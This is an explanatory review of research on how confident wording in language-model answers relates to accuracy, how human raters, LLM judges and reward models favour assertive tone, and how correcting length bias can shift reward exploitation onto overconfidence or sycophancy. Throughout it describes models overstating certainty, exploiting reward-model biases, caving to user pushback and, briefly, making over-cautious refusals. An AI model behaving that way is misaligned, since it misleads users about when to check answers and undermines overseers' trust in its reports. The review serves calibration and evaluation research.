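Assertiveness, which is how certain an answer sounds whether or not it is right, is partly a matter of substance. If an answer says that February 1900 had "probably 28" days, deleting "probably" removes a warning that the answer may be wrong, whereas deleting asterisks around "28" leaves the claim unchanged. Corrections that treat a feature the same way in every answer, as most of those for length and markdown do, are therefore poorly suited to assertiveness. The sentiment control tried on Chatbot Arena doesn't cover it either, since a cheerful answer can still sound hesitant.

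Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions. It sounds certain about 80 of them and gets 76 of those right. It hedges on the other 20 and gets 10 right. A user with time to check 20 answers can check the hedged ones and find 10 of the 14 mistakes. If an editor rewrote all 100 answers in the same neutral tone, the user would have to pick 20 at random and would find about three mistakes.

### Scoring tone and correctness together

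The hedges in this example help because they match the assistant's accuracy. Confident wording is a fault only when the accuracy doesn't support it, so a score for tone has to take correctness into account. One suitable formula uses the Brier score, a rule devised for grading weather forecasts:

score = y − (c − y)²

Here y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and c is the probability, as conveyed by the wording, that the answer is right. The table uses assumed values of c, 95% for "definitely" and 60% for "probably, but check".

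| Answer about February 1900 | Right? | Tone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Definitely 28." | Yes | Confident | 1.00 |
| "Probably 28, but check." | Yes | Hedged | 0.84 |
| "Probably 29, but check." | No | Hedged | −0.36 |
| "Definitely 29." | No | Confident | −0.90 |

Confident wording raises the score by 0.16 when the answer is right and lowers it by 0.54 when the answer is wrong, so it raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 77.5%. A model that could convey any probability would maximize its expected score by conveying its true chance of being right, p. Its expected score would then be p², so becoming more accurate would still raise it.

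Simpler rules get at least one of the four cases wrong. When the correct answer is 28, a fixed bonus for sounding certain ranks "definitely 29" above "probably 29", and a fixed penalty ranks "probably 28" above "definitely 28". A score that ignores tone gives both wrong answers the same score, although only "probably 29" tells the reader the answer may be wrong.

### Do models sound as sure as they are?

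Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, compared a model's certainty with the assertiveness of its wording. GPT-4 judged whether political statements were true, explained each verdict and gave an uncertainty score, which the researchers calibrated against fact-checkers' verdicts. They measured the assertiveness of the explanations with a version of GPT-4o trained on human ratings of other texts. The rank correlation between certainty and assertiveness was only 0.3.

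They then asked 467 Americans to rate how assertive such explanations sounded. These ratings agreed fairly well with the automatic ones (0.59), but the model's certainty correlated only weakly with both the automatic ratings (0.05) and the human ones (0.15). This is partly because GPT-4o had rewritten many of the survey's explanations to sound more or less assertive, regardless of how certain the original verdict was. But even among explanations of medium assertiveness, the correlation between certainty and human ratings was only 0.19. Ghafouri and colleagues note that they tested whether assertiveness rises and falls with certainty, so a model could pass their test and still sound too sure on average.

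### Errors that people miss

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) provides early evidence that confident wording hides mistakes. Five language models summarised news articles, described products and answered how-to questions. Some prompts included a hidden instruction to be cautious and uncertain, and others an instruction to be authoritative and persuasive. Crowd workers marked factual errors and were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked a sample of 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rate. The table leaves out refusals.

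| Hidden instruction | Answers with factual errors, crowd | Answers with factual errors, researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers, while crowd workers found the fewest there. Crowd workers reported errors about 57% as often as the researchers did in the cautious answers, but only 9% as often in the assertive ones. Complex vocabulary didn't have this effect. Crowd workers reported errors in 5.1% of answers written in simple language and 4.4% of those written in complex language.

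However, the instructions changed more than the tone. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, and the errors in the assertive answers may have been harder to spot for other reasons. The researchers also acknowledge that their own error counts aren't entirely free of bias.

A separate group rated each answer's overall quality, and these ratings correlated with assertiveness at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues say they can't tell whether assertive answers seem better or good answers seem more assertive. They also found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers got similar quality ratings. They call this preliminary, because the models differed in other ways too.

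Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, isolated tone more cleanly by swapping only a few words. Each of their 800 participants saw one image with a short description of a situation, and an AI's reasoning about whether the behaviour in it was morally acceptable. The researchers left some of this reasoning intact and introduced an omission, a contradiction or an invented detail into the rest. They then made its tone hedged, neutral or confident with words such as "might", "likely" or "definitely", respectively. Participants reported whether the reasoning contained an error, and rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

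| Tone | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

In the regression, confident tone had a coefficient of −0.49, so it lowered the odds of reporting an error by 39% compared with neutral tone. The percentages in the table imply a smaller drop of about 23%. They appear to include cases with intact reasoning, because participants reported errors in about 58% of the flawed cases, a higher rate than the table shows for any tone. Some of the difference between tones could therefore come from fewer false alarms, which would be an improvement. Confident tone had its largest effect on omissions, which were also the hardest errors to notice.

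Tone had no detectable effect on agreement or trust, so asking people whether they trust an answer may not reveal that its tone has made them less careful. But participants who noticed an error in flawed reasoning rated their trust in it 1.99 on average, while those who missed the error rated it 3.12, nearly the same as the 3.23 for intact reasoning. The study doesn't show that confident wording gets an answer more votes, and reasoning about moral judgments may not be typical of what chatbots write.

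### When people reject a confident AI

Confidence doesn't always make people accept what an AI tells them. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* by Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), 373 participants read short accounts of events such as car accidents, saw a supposed lie detector's verdict on each, and gave their own judgment. Both the verdicts and the judgments used a scale from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true). The researchers had expected people to stay closer to an accurate detector when it was more confident. Instead, their judgments were further from confident verdicts, especially when the detector called an account a lie.

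Part of this pattern may come from the scale. Suppose a participant who is inclined to believe people ignored the detector and always answered +20. That answer would be 65 points away from a verdict of −45 but only 25 away from one of −5 or +45, even though the detector's confidence had no effect on it.

The loss of accuracy is clearer. The better of the two detectors had an AUC of 0.90, meaning that it would score a true account higher than a false one 90% of the time. The people it advised had an AUC of 0.76, so they would have been more accurate if they had accepted its verdicts.

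Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume others are honest and see a social cost in accusing someone of lying. Participants who thought they were better than the detector also made judgments that differed more from its own. The detector's confidence appeared as a position on a slider, so the result may not apply to words such as "definitely". Still, the result suggests that the effect of confidence depends on what the AI is confident about and on whether people have their own view.

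### Reward models prefer high confidence

Scoring the same answer with different levels of stated confidence tests how a reward model responds to tone alone. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took answers from RewardBench and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to one copy and "Confidence: 2" to another, with a prompt explaining the scale. The reward models consistently gave the copy with the higher number a better score.

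That preference is reasonable when the answer is good, but the models had the same preference for answers that RewardBench marks as the worse of a pair. When the researchers gave the worse answer a high number and the better one a low number, the models chose the worse answer much more often than they did without the numbers.

This bias may help explain why RLHF makes models overconfident. Models were asked to answer common-sense questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. Those trained only with supervised fine-tuning used a wide range of ratings, but after PPO or DPO, models mostly chose ratings near the top. Because the experiments used explicit numbers, they don't show how strongly reward models respond to ordinary confident wording.

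### Judges penalise hedging

LLM judges show a different bias. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the EMBER benchmark. In one part, a judge decides whether a model's answer to a question is correct, given a reference answer. The researchers added phrases such as "I am confident that" or "I'm not sure, but" to the model's answers without changing the facts. The table shows how often two judges marked GPT-4's answers accurately.

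| Judge | GPT-4's answer | Certainty phrase | No phrase | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Correct | 90.1% | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | Wrong | 61.6% | 46.8% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | Correct | 94.4% | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | Wrong | 73.7% | 67.9% | 76.2% |

The smaller judge rejected more than half of the correct answers when they contained a hedge. It also rejected far more of the wrong ones, but only because it rejected hedged answers in general. The judge was given the reference answer, so it could have checked correctness without using the hedge as a clue.

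Certainty phrases also made both judges reject more answers, though the effect was much smaller. Both judges accepted answers most often when the answers made no comment on certainty, so they were not rewarding confidence.

In another part of EMBER, LLM judges choose between two answers. Adding hedges to a stronger model's answers made them switch to a weaker model's answer in over 30% of cases. Human judges went by correctness and ignored the hedges. All the LLM judges date from 2024 or earlier, and the larger ones were less affected, so current models may do better.

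*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested how assertive wording affects judges' verdicts. A language model wrote two equivalent summaries of the same document, and the researchers made one sound more assertive without changing its content. With an ordinary prompt, between 4% and 11% of verdicts moved towards the assertive summary, depending on the judge. When the prompt told judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, the shift grew to between 8% and 14%. The judges' explanations often described the assertive wording as precise.

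This seems to contradict the small penalty for certainty phrases in EMBER, but EMBER tested comments about the answer, such as "I am confident that", while the newer study made the phrasing assertive throughout. The newer study's five judges were also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the paper gives no confidence intervals.

### Calibrated reward training

Leng and colleagues propose two remedies. The first, PPO-M, retrains an existing reward model on preference pairs with random confidence numbers added. Each answer appears once with a high number and once with a low one, and the loss is

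−log σ(r(preferred, high) − r(preferred, low)) − log σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

The first term rewards high confidence in preferred answers, and the second rewards low confidence in rejected ones. If annotators prefer answers of a certain kind 70% of the time, the loss is smallest when a high confidence score adds ln(70/30), or 0.85, to their reward. If annotators prefer them 30% of the time, a high score should subtract 0.85.

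The second remedy, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores while the language model trains. It first removes the stated confidence from the answer and gets the reward, r, for what remains. It then compares r with r̄, a running average of recent rewards, and calculates

adjusted reward = r + 2(r − r̄)(s − 0.5)

where s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the running average is 0.8:

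| Reward without the confidence line | Stated confidence 0.9 | Stated confidence 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (above average) | 1.52 | 1.04 |
| 0.4 (below average) | 0.08 | 0.56 |

High confidence now raises the reward of an above-average answer and lowers that of a below-average one.

The researchers measured calibration using expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. A model that states 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time has an error of 20 points. On school maths questions, PPO-M reduced this error for a Llama 3 model by 6.44 points compared with ordinary PPO, and raised accuracy by 2.73 points. Both methods improved calibration across six datasets without a general loss of accuracy.

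Neither PPO-M nor PPO-C checks whether an answer is correct. PPO-M treats the preferred answer as the good one, although annotators may have preferred it because its confident tone hid a mistake. PPO-C relies on the reward model, so if that model gives higher scores to answers with headings, the language model will learn to state high confidence in those answers. PPO-C also compares each reward with a running average over many prompts, so a reward may be above average only because the prompt was easy.

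Both methods are also better at rewarding a model for moving its confidence in the right direction than for stating the right level. In PPO-C, the adjusted reward is linear in the stated confidence s, so it is highest at either 0 or 1, depending on whether the answer is likely to earn an above-average reward. Stating 70% confidence has no advantage over these extremes, even when 70% is accurate. The formula therefore favours exaggeration, although training stops well short of the extremes and the measured improvement is real.

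### Scoring confidence against correct answers

The Brier formula avoids this problem because its squared term makes the true probability the best one to state. It can be applied to the assistant with 100 questions, which is right 95% of the time when it sounds certain and 50% of the time when it hedges:

| What the assistant states | Average score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| 95% for the first group and 50% for the second | 0.77 | 0 |
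| 86% for every answer | 0.74 | 0 |
| 100% for every answer | 0.72 | 14 points |

An assistant that gets 86 of 100 answers right and states 86% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help the user decide which answers to check. Calibration error alone can't detect this problem, so a developer also needs to measure whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Leng and colleagues include such a measure, and their two methods improved it too.

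The Brier formula needs questions with known answers, such as maths problems, and a cover letter has no correct answer to supply y. The formula also needs a number for c. A developer can ask the model to state one, but most people read words rather than numbers, and they interpret "probably" differently. An automatic rating of assertiveness could supply an approximate number, but it would contain errors, since its correlation with human ratings is 0.59. A model trained only on stated numbers might also learn to give well-calibrated ones while its prose stays as assertive as before.

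### Checking the claims apart from the wording

A judge can also examine an answer's claims before it forms an overall preference. In what Tapwal and colleagues call Proof-Before-Preference, the judge first writes notes on each criterion and quotes the supporting text. It can't change these notes later and must base its scores on them alone. With this procedure, assertive wording changed at most 2% of verdicts.

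The summaries in each pair were equivalent, though, so a judge that always declared a tie would have scored perfectly. This judge declared ties in 82–94% of comparisons where it saw no labels, while the ordinary prompt produced almost none. The result therefore shows resistance to tone but not a better ability to find mistakes. The judge also reads the assertive text before writing its notes, so tone can still influence them.

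A stricter version would have one model rewrite the answer as a list of claims without hedges or emphasis, and another check each claim without seeing the original. "Definitely 29" and "probably 29" would both become "February 1900 had 29 days" and get the same mark for correctness. The grader would then score how well the confidence of the original wording fits that mark, as in the table of four cases.

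A list of claims doesn't show what an answer has left out. Park and colleagues gave six AI models the flawed reasoning from their study, and the models detected 70–94% of contradictions but only 30–68% of omissions. Prompting the models specifically about omissions raised detection to 90% but also caused false alarms on half of the intact reasoning.

Human annotators find it hard to separate these judgments too. When Hosking and colleagues showed crowd workers answers written for a different prompt, the workers correctly marked them as irrelevant, but also reported more factual errors in them. Having one person check the facts and another rate the overall answer would at least keep a poor general impression from affecting the fact check.

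Removing tone is safe in the fact-checking step because the original wording remains available. It is riskier in a reward model, because a language model trained with it would have no incentive to hedge when unsure. Other corrections, such as a length penalty, could then remove hedges by accident because hedges add words. In one experiment, a length penalty produced overconfidence.

Developers might be able to remove one part of an assertive tone and keep the rest. In *LLM Assertiveness can be Mechanistically Decomposed into Emotional and Logical Components*, Tsujimura and Tagade (2025) found that a small Llama model's representations of assertive texts fell into two separate groups, one of emotional appeals and one of arguments from evidence and statistics. A developer would have more reason to discount the emotional appeals, because arguments from evidence overlap with substance. But only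 25 of the 645 texts counted as highly assertive, and the group labels came from ChatGPT's summaries, so the finding needs further research before it can be turned into a method.

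## Checking that a bias was removed and not moved

A reward model that no longer prefers long answers still has its other preferences, and a language model trained on it can still exploit them. For example, a length penalty may shorten answers by removing hedges, which makes them overconfident. Lamparth and colleagues use the term reward bias substitution for cases where one bias is removed from a reward and optimisation then exploits a correlated one. Most tests of reward models can't detect this because they use answers collected beforehand.

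### Why the usual test passes

The audit distribution is the fixed set of answers on which a developer tests a reward model, such as the pairs in RewardBench. The policy-induced distribution is the set of answers that the language model in training (the "policy" in reinforcement learning) produces after optimisation against the reward model. The two can differ greatly, as when a model trained with ordinary DPO produced answers twice as long as those in its training data.

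Many corrections estimate how fast the reward rises with a feature on the audit answers, then subtract that amount. The simplest version fits a linear regression:

reward = g₁ · length + g₂ · confidence + … + remainder

corrected reward = reward − g₁ · length

If the developer reruns the regression on the same answers, the length coefficient must be zero and the confidence coefficient must be unchanged. A zero length coefficient therefore shows only that the developer did the subtraction correctly.

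Suppose a reward model gives 0.5 points for a correct answer, 0.01 for each token and 0.02 for each percentage point of stated confidence. Best-of-n selection chooses among four answers to the question about February 1900:

| Answer | Tokens | Stated confidence | Original reward | Without the length term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28, with the rule, the working and a note on other calendars | 120 | 60% | 2.9 | 1.7 |
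| 28, with the rule | 40 | 70% | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| "Possibly 28" | 10 | 50% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| "Definitely 29, because 1900 is divisible by 4" | 20 | 100% | 2.2 | 2.0 |

After the correction, the reward selects the most overconfident answer, which is wrong, instead of the longest answer, which is correct. Confidence earns the same number of points as before, but the length bonus no longer outweighs it.

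An audit could still show a large improvement. For example, a correct 40-token answer and a wrong 120-token answer might both state 70% confidence. The original reward scores the wrong answer higher, at 2.6 to 2.3, and the corrected reward scores the correct one higher, at 1.9 to 1.4. On a test set of such pairs, accuracy would rise from 0% to 100%.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues looked for this effect in real training. They trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). This reinforcement-learning method samples several answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The reward was the score from the Skywork-V2 Llama model, which does well on RM-Bench, minus a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They ran each setting with four random seeds.

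They then tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on TriviaQA, where a model has to supply the answer itself. On TriviaQA the models also gave a probability that each answer was right.

| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tokens per answer | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
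| Mean stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error, in points | 26 | 25 | 30 | 41 |

With the heavier penalty, answers became shorter and more confident, and TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 points. Confidence also became a poorer guide to correctness, as the chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. Training without a penalty had little effect on any of these measures, so the penalty was responsible. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed these problems.

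The table gives stronger evidence that the models became less accurate than that they became more confident. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, 15 from lost accuracy and 4 from added confidence. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty removed hedging, which reward models score lower anyway. They didn't test whether the trained models earned more reward by expressing confidence, or whether the penalty made them refuse more questions.

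The heavier penalty also overcorrected for length. Training without a penalty had lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, perhaps partly because the setup cut answers off at 256. A penalty of 4 brought the average back to about where it started, roughly as a correction should, and the changes in confidence and accuracy were small enough to be noise. The damage was clear only at a penalty of 8, which made answers 22 tokens shorter than the untrained model's. Even there, the accuracy figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 29% to 52%. The experiment covers one language model, one reward model and one set of prompts, and it did not measure whether people would have found the shorter answers more useful on open-ended requests.

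Other work suggests that a bias other than confidence can replace the one removed. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Miao and colleagues, who trained three larger models with a length penalty and a different reward model. Win rates still declined late in training, and the remaining fault was over-cautious refusals, nearly the opposite of overconfidence. Miao and colleagues showed these refusals with examples and didn't measure whether the penalty had made the problem worse.

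A bias could move to many other attributes. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy audited the same Skywork reward model by rewriting answers without changing their length. The model rewarded 10 of the 17 attributes they tried that an LLM judge disliked, including invented supporting details, a made-up quotation from a named official, and triple spaces between words.

### Six outcomes

To check whether a correction removed a bias or moved it, a developer trains one language model on the original reward and another on the corrected reward. The developer then compares the models' answers on true quality, such as accuracy, and on features that should be irrelevant to quality and that the correction didn't target.

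| Quality of the answers | Other irrelevant features unchanged | Another irrelevant feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Success | Contaminated success |
| Unchanged | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Fell | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Contaminated success is the outcome easiest to mistake for real success. Because the answers did improve, people have little reason to look for the new bias, and the next round of training may make it worse.

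Overcorrection can happen because the developer subtracted too much or because the feature carried useful information, as length does when correct answers include the working. To find out which, the developer can repeat the test with a quarter, a half and three quarters of the correction. If one of these gives better answers than no correction, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the feature probably carried useful information, and the developer should reconsider whether to remove it.

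The outcome can also depend on which audit answers the developer used to estimate the correction. Suppose the reward falls with length among very short answers and rises with length among longer ones. An audit set of very short answers then gives a negative coefficient for length, and subtracting the estimated length effect adds a bonus for longer answers. When Lamparth and colleagues simulated a curved reward like this, changing only the average of the targeted feature in the audit set switched the result from contaminated success to harmful substitution.

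All these labels require someone to decide which features are irrelevant. Lamparth and colleagues treat stated confidence as irrelevant to factual accuracy. This is reasonable for a trivia test, but confidence that matches accuracy is useful to a reader. They also compare only averages, so they could miss a model that has started to state the same confidence for every answer.

### What a fixed set of answers can't show

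Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from the audit answers alone can always separate success from contaminated success, harmful substitution and overcorrection, even if the developer knows the true quality of every audit answer. This applies to ranking accuracy, style-controlled accuracy such as RM-Bench's, and any combination of such scores.

The proof describes one reward model and one correction that lead to different outcomes with different starting models. In a simplified version, the reward adds one point for each standard deviation of length, confidence and quality, and the correction deletes the length term. The fully trained model's answers then become shorter, and whatever went along with length in the starting model's answers changes too:

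change in a feature = −(its correlation with length) / β

Here β is again the weight of the RLHF penalty. The table uses β = 1 and follows the four cases in the proof, with one sign reversed so that confidence rises.

| Starting model | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
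| 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four rows use the same audit answers, so each audit score is the same in every row. Removing the reward for length helps starting model 1, which tends to pad its bad answers, but harms starting model 4, whose answers are longer when they have more content.

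The proof assumes that training reaches its theoretical optimum and that the audit answers don't come from the starting model. If the answers did come from it, a developer who knew β could estimate the outcome of training by giving more weight to the answers that training will favour. That estimate becomes unreliable when the trained model writes answers that the starting model almost never wrote. The example uses a linear reward and normally distributed features only because they make it easy to solve.

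The result shows that an audit can mislead, but not how often. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise and optimised a language model against each. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-n selection and 0.61 with those of PPO. Audit scores are therefore useful for discarding bad reward models early, but two reward models with similar scores can still lead to quite different results.

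A second theorem is that measuring quality and the other features on the optimised answers is enough to tell the outcomes apart. This is nearly true by definition, since those measurements define the outcomes. The difficult part in practice is measuring true quality.

Ranking accuracy also doesn't detect changes in the scale of the rewards. In the earlier calculation for β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.20 made the longer of two answers 7.4 times as likely as the shorter one. If a correction halves every gap, the rankings stay the same but the odds drop to 2.7 to 1. Answers could then become shorter just because training has less influence on everything, including quality.

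### Two length corrections tested again

Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published corrections, the calibration by Huang and colleagues and the method in *One Bias After Another* that removes the length direction. A small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and five reward models each chose the best one with and without each correction.

On AlpacaEval's prompts, calibration reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when the answers to all prompts were pooled. But best-of-n selection compares answers to the same prompt, and among those the average strength rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The table shows the correlation within prompts and the length-controlled win rate of the answers chosen with each correction against those chosen without one.

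| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | Correlation, calibration | Correlation, direction removed | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
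| Skywork-V2 Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Calibration turned three models' preference for long answers into a preference for short ones. On school maths questions it did the reverse, and all five models ended up with a preference for longer answers. One of them, RM-RB2, chose a correct answer for 71.5% of these questions before calibration and 67.9% after.

Removing the length direction worked better overall, with a win rate above 50% for four of the five models. But the correlation within prompts doesn't reliably predict the result either. The RM-RB2 model had almost no length preference after this correction, yet it had the lowest win rate in the table. The smallest Skywork model acquired the strongest preference for short answers under calibration, but its choices still improved a little.

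The comparison isn't neutral, because the paper that ran it shares authors with *One Bias After Another*. The comparison also tested calibration only at its standard strength. Since nobody measured confidence or sycophancy in the chosen answers, the losses could be due to either overcorrection or substitution.

### Length and sycophancy

Removing a bias toward length could also leave a bias toward sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, in its place. Lamparth and colleagues looked for a connection between length and sycophancy in 14,375 answers from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Other Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault in every case.

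Answers that an LLM judge classed as taking the poster's side were on average 124.5 characters shorter than the others, after accounting for differences between models and posts (95% interval 109 to 140), possibly because telling people they were wrong takes some explaining. If so, a length penalty would favour agreeing with them. However, when the models gave only a verdict in a separate request, that verdict had no reliable connection with the length of their full answers.

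However, Beigi and colleagues, whom the paper also cites, found that a model trained to exploit a reward for verbosity became more sycophantic too. In the GRPO experiment, the length penalty didn't clearly change sycophancy. When a user questioned a correct answer, the models abandoned it 58% of the time without a penalty, 65% with the lighter penalty and 60% with the heavier one. So there is evidence that length and sycophancy are linked, but none yet that a length penalty makes a model more sycophantic.

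### What 30 published methods reported

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning and found that none reported enough to confirm that the bias reduction had succeeded. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence is the retest just described. Twelve others measured quality after optimisation and found an improvement, but didn't report what happened to a stated list of other features. The remaining 13 didn't measure quality after optimisation. None of the 30 measured confidence in the optimised answers.

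The methods may still have worked. ODIN's comparisons at matched lengths, for example, are evidence that its answers improved, though they can't rule out a new bias. Certification is also a demanding standard, and the paper that applies it also proposed it. But readers can't tell whether each of the twelve reported improvements is a success or a contaminated success.

Evaluations that use a model's own answers, such as AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, give a rough measure of quality after training. They aren't enough to establish that a bias was removed, because a higher win rate could come from a new bias.

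### A checklist for a corrected reward

The first six steps apply to any correction of a reward model, and most of them also apply to DPO, where the developer compares the models trained with and without the correction. The seventh step applies wherever there is an explicit reward.

1. Before running anything, write down which features the reward should ignore, which it should keep, and how large a change would matter. Otherwise it is too easy to decide afterwards that an unwelcome change was harmless.

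2. Choose at least two starting models from different families. Optimise each one against both the original and the corrected reward, and keep the untrained models for comparison. Selecting the best of 64 answers is a cheap first test. A short reinforcement-learning run comes closer to real use and needs several seeds, since results can vary as widely as the TriviaQA scores did.

3. Measure length, stated confidence, sycophancy and correctness in the answers that result, along with formatting if the correction didn't target it. Test correctness on questions that the model has to answer in its own words as well as on multiple-choice ones. For confidence, check both the average and whether it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. For sycophancy, question the model's correct answers and count how many it abandons.

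4. Calculate any remaining preference for length among answers to the same prompt, without pooling the prompts.

5. Compare the two sets of answers at equal length as well as overall. The corrected reward should produce better answers of, say, 170 tokens than the original reward does. If it wins only when lengths differ, the judge may simply like the new length. If it ties at equal length but loses overall, the answers have probably become too short for what people asked. The judge in these comparisons should not be the reward model under test or one built to the same specification.

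6. If quality fell, repeat the test with weaker versions of the correction and publish the whole curve.

7. Report the standard deviation of the rewards on a fixed set of answers before and after the correction. If it changed, rescale the corrected rewards and run the comparison again, so that a weaker reward isn't mistaken for a less biased one.

If a correction passes, the developer should claim only that the bias did not move to another feature on the list. Few lists would have included triple spaces between words, for example, so someone should also read a few dozen of the optimised answers next to the originals and note anything that has become more common.
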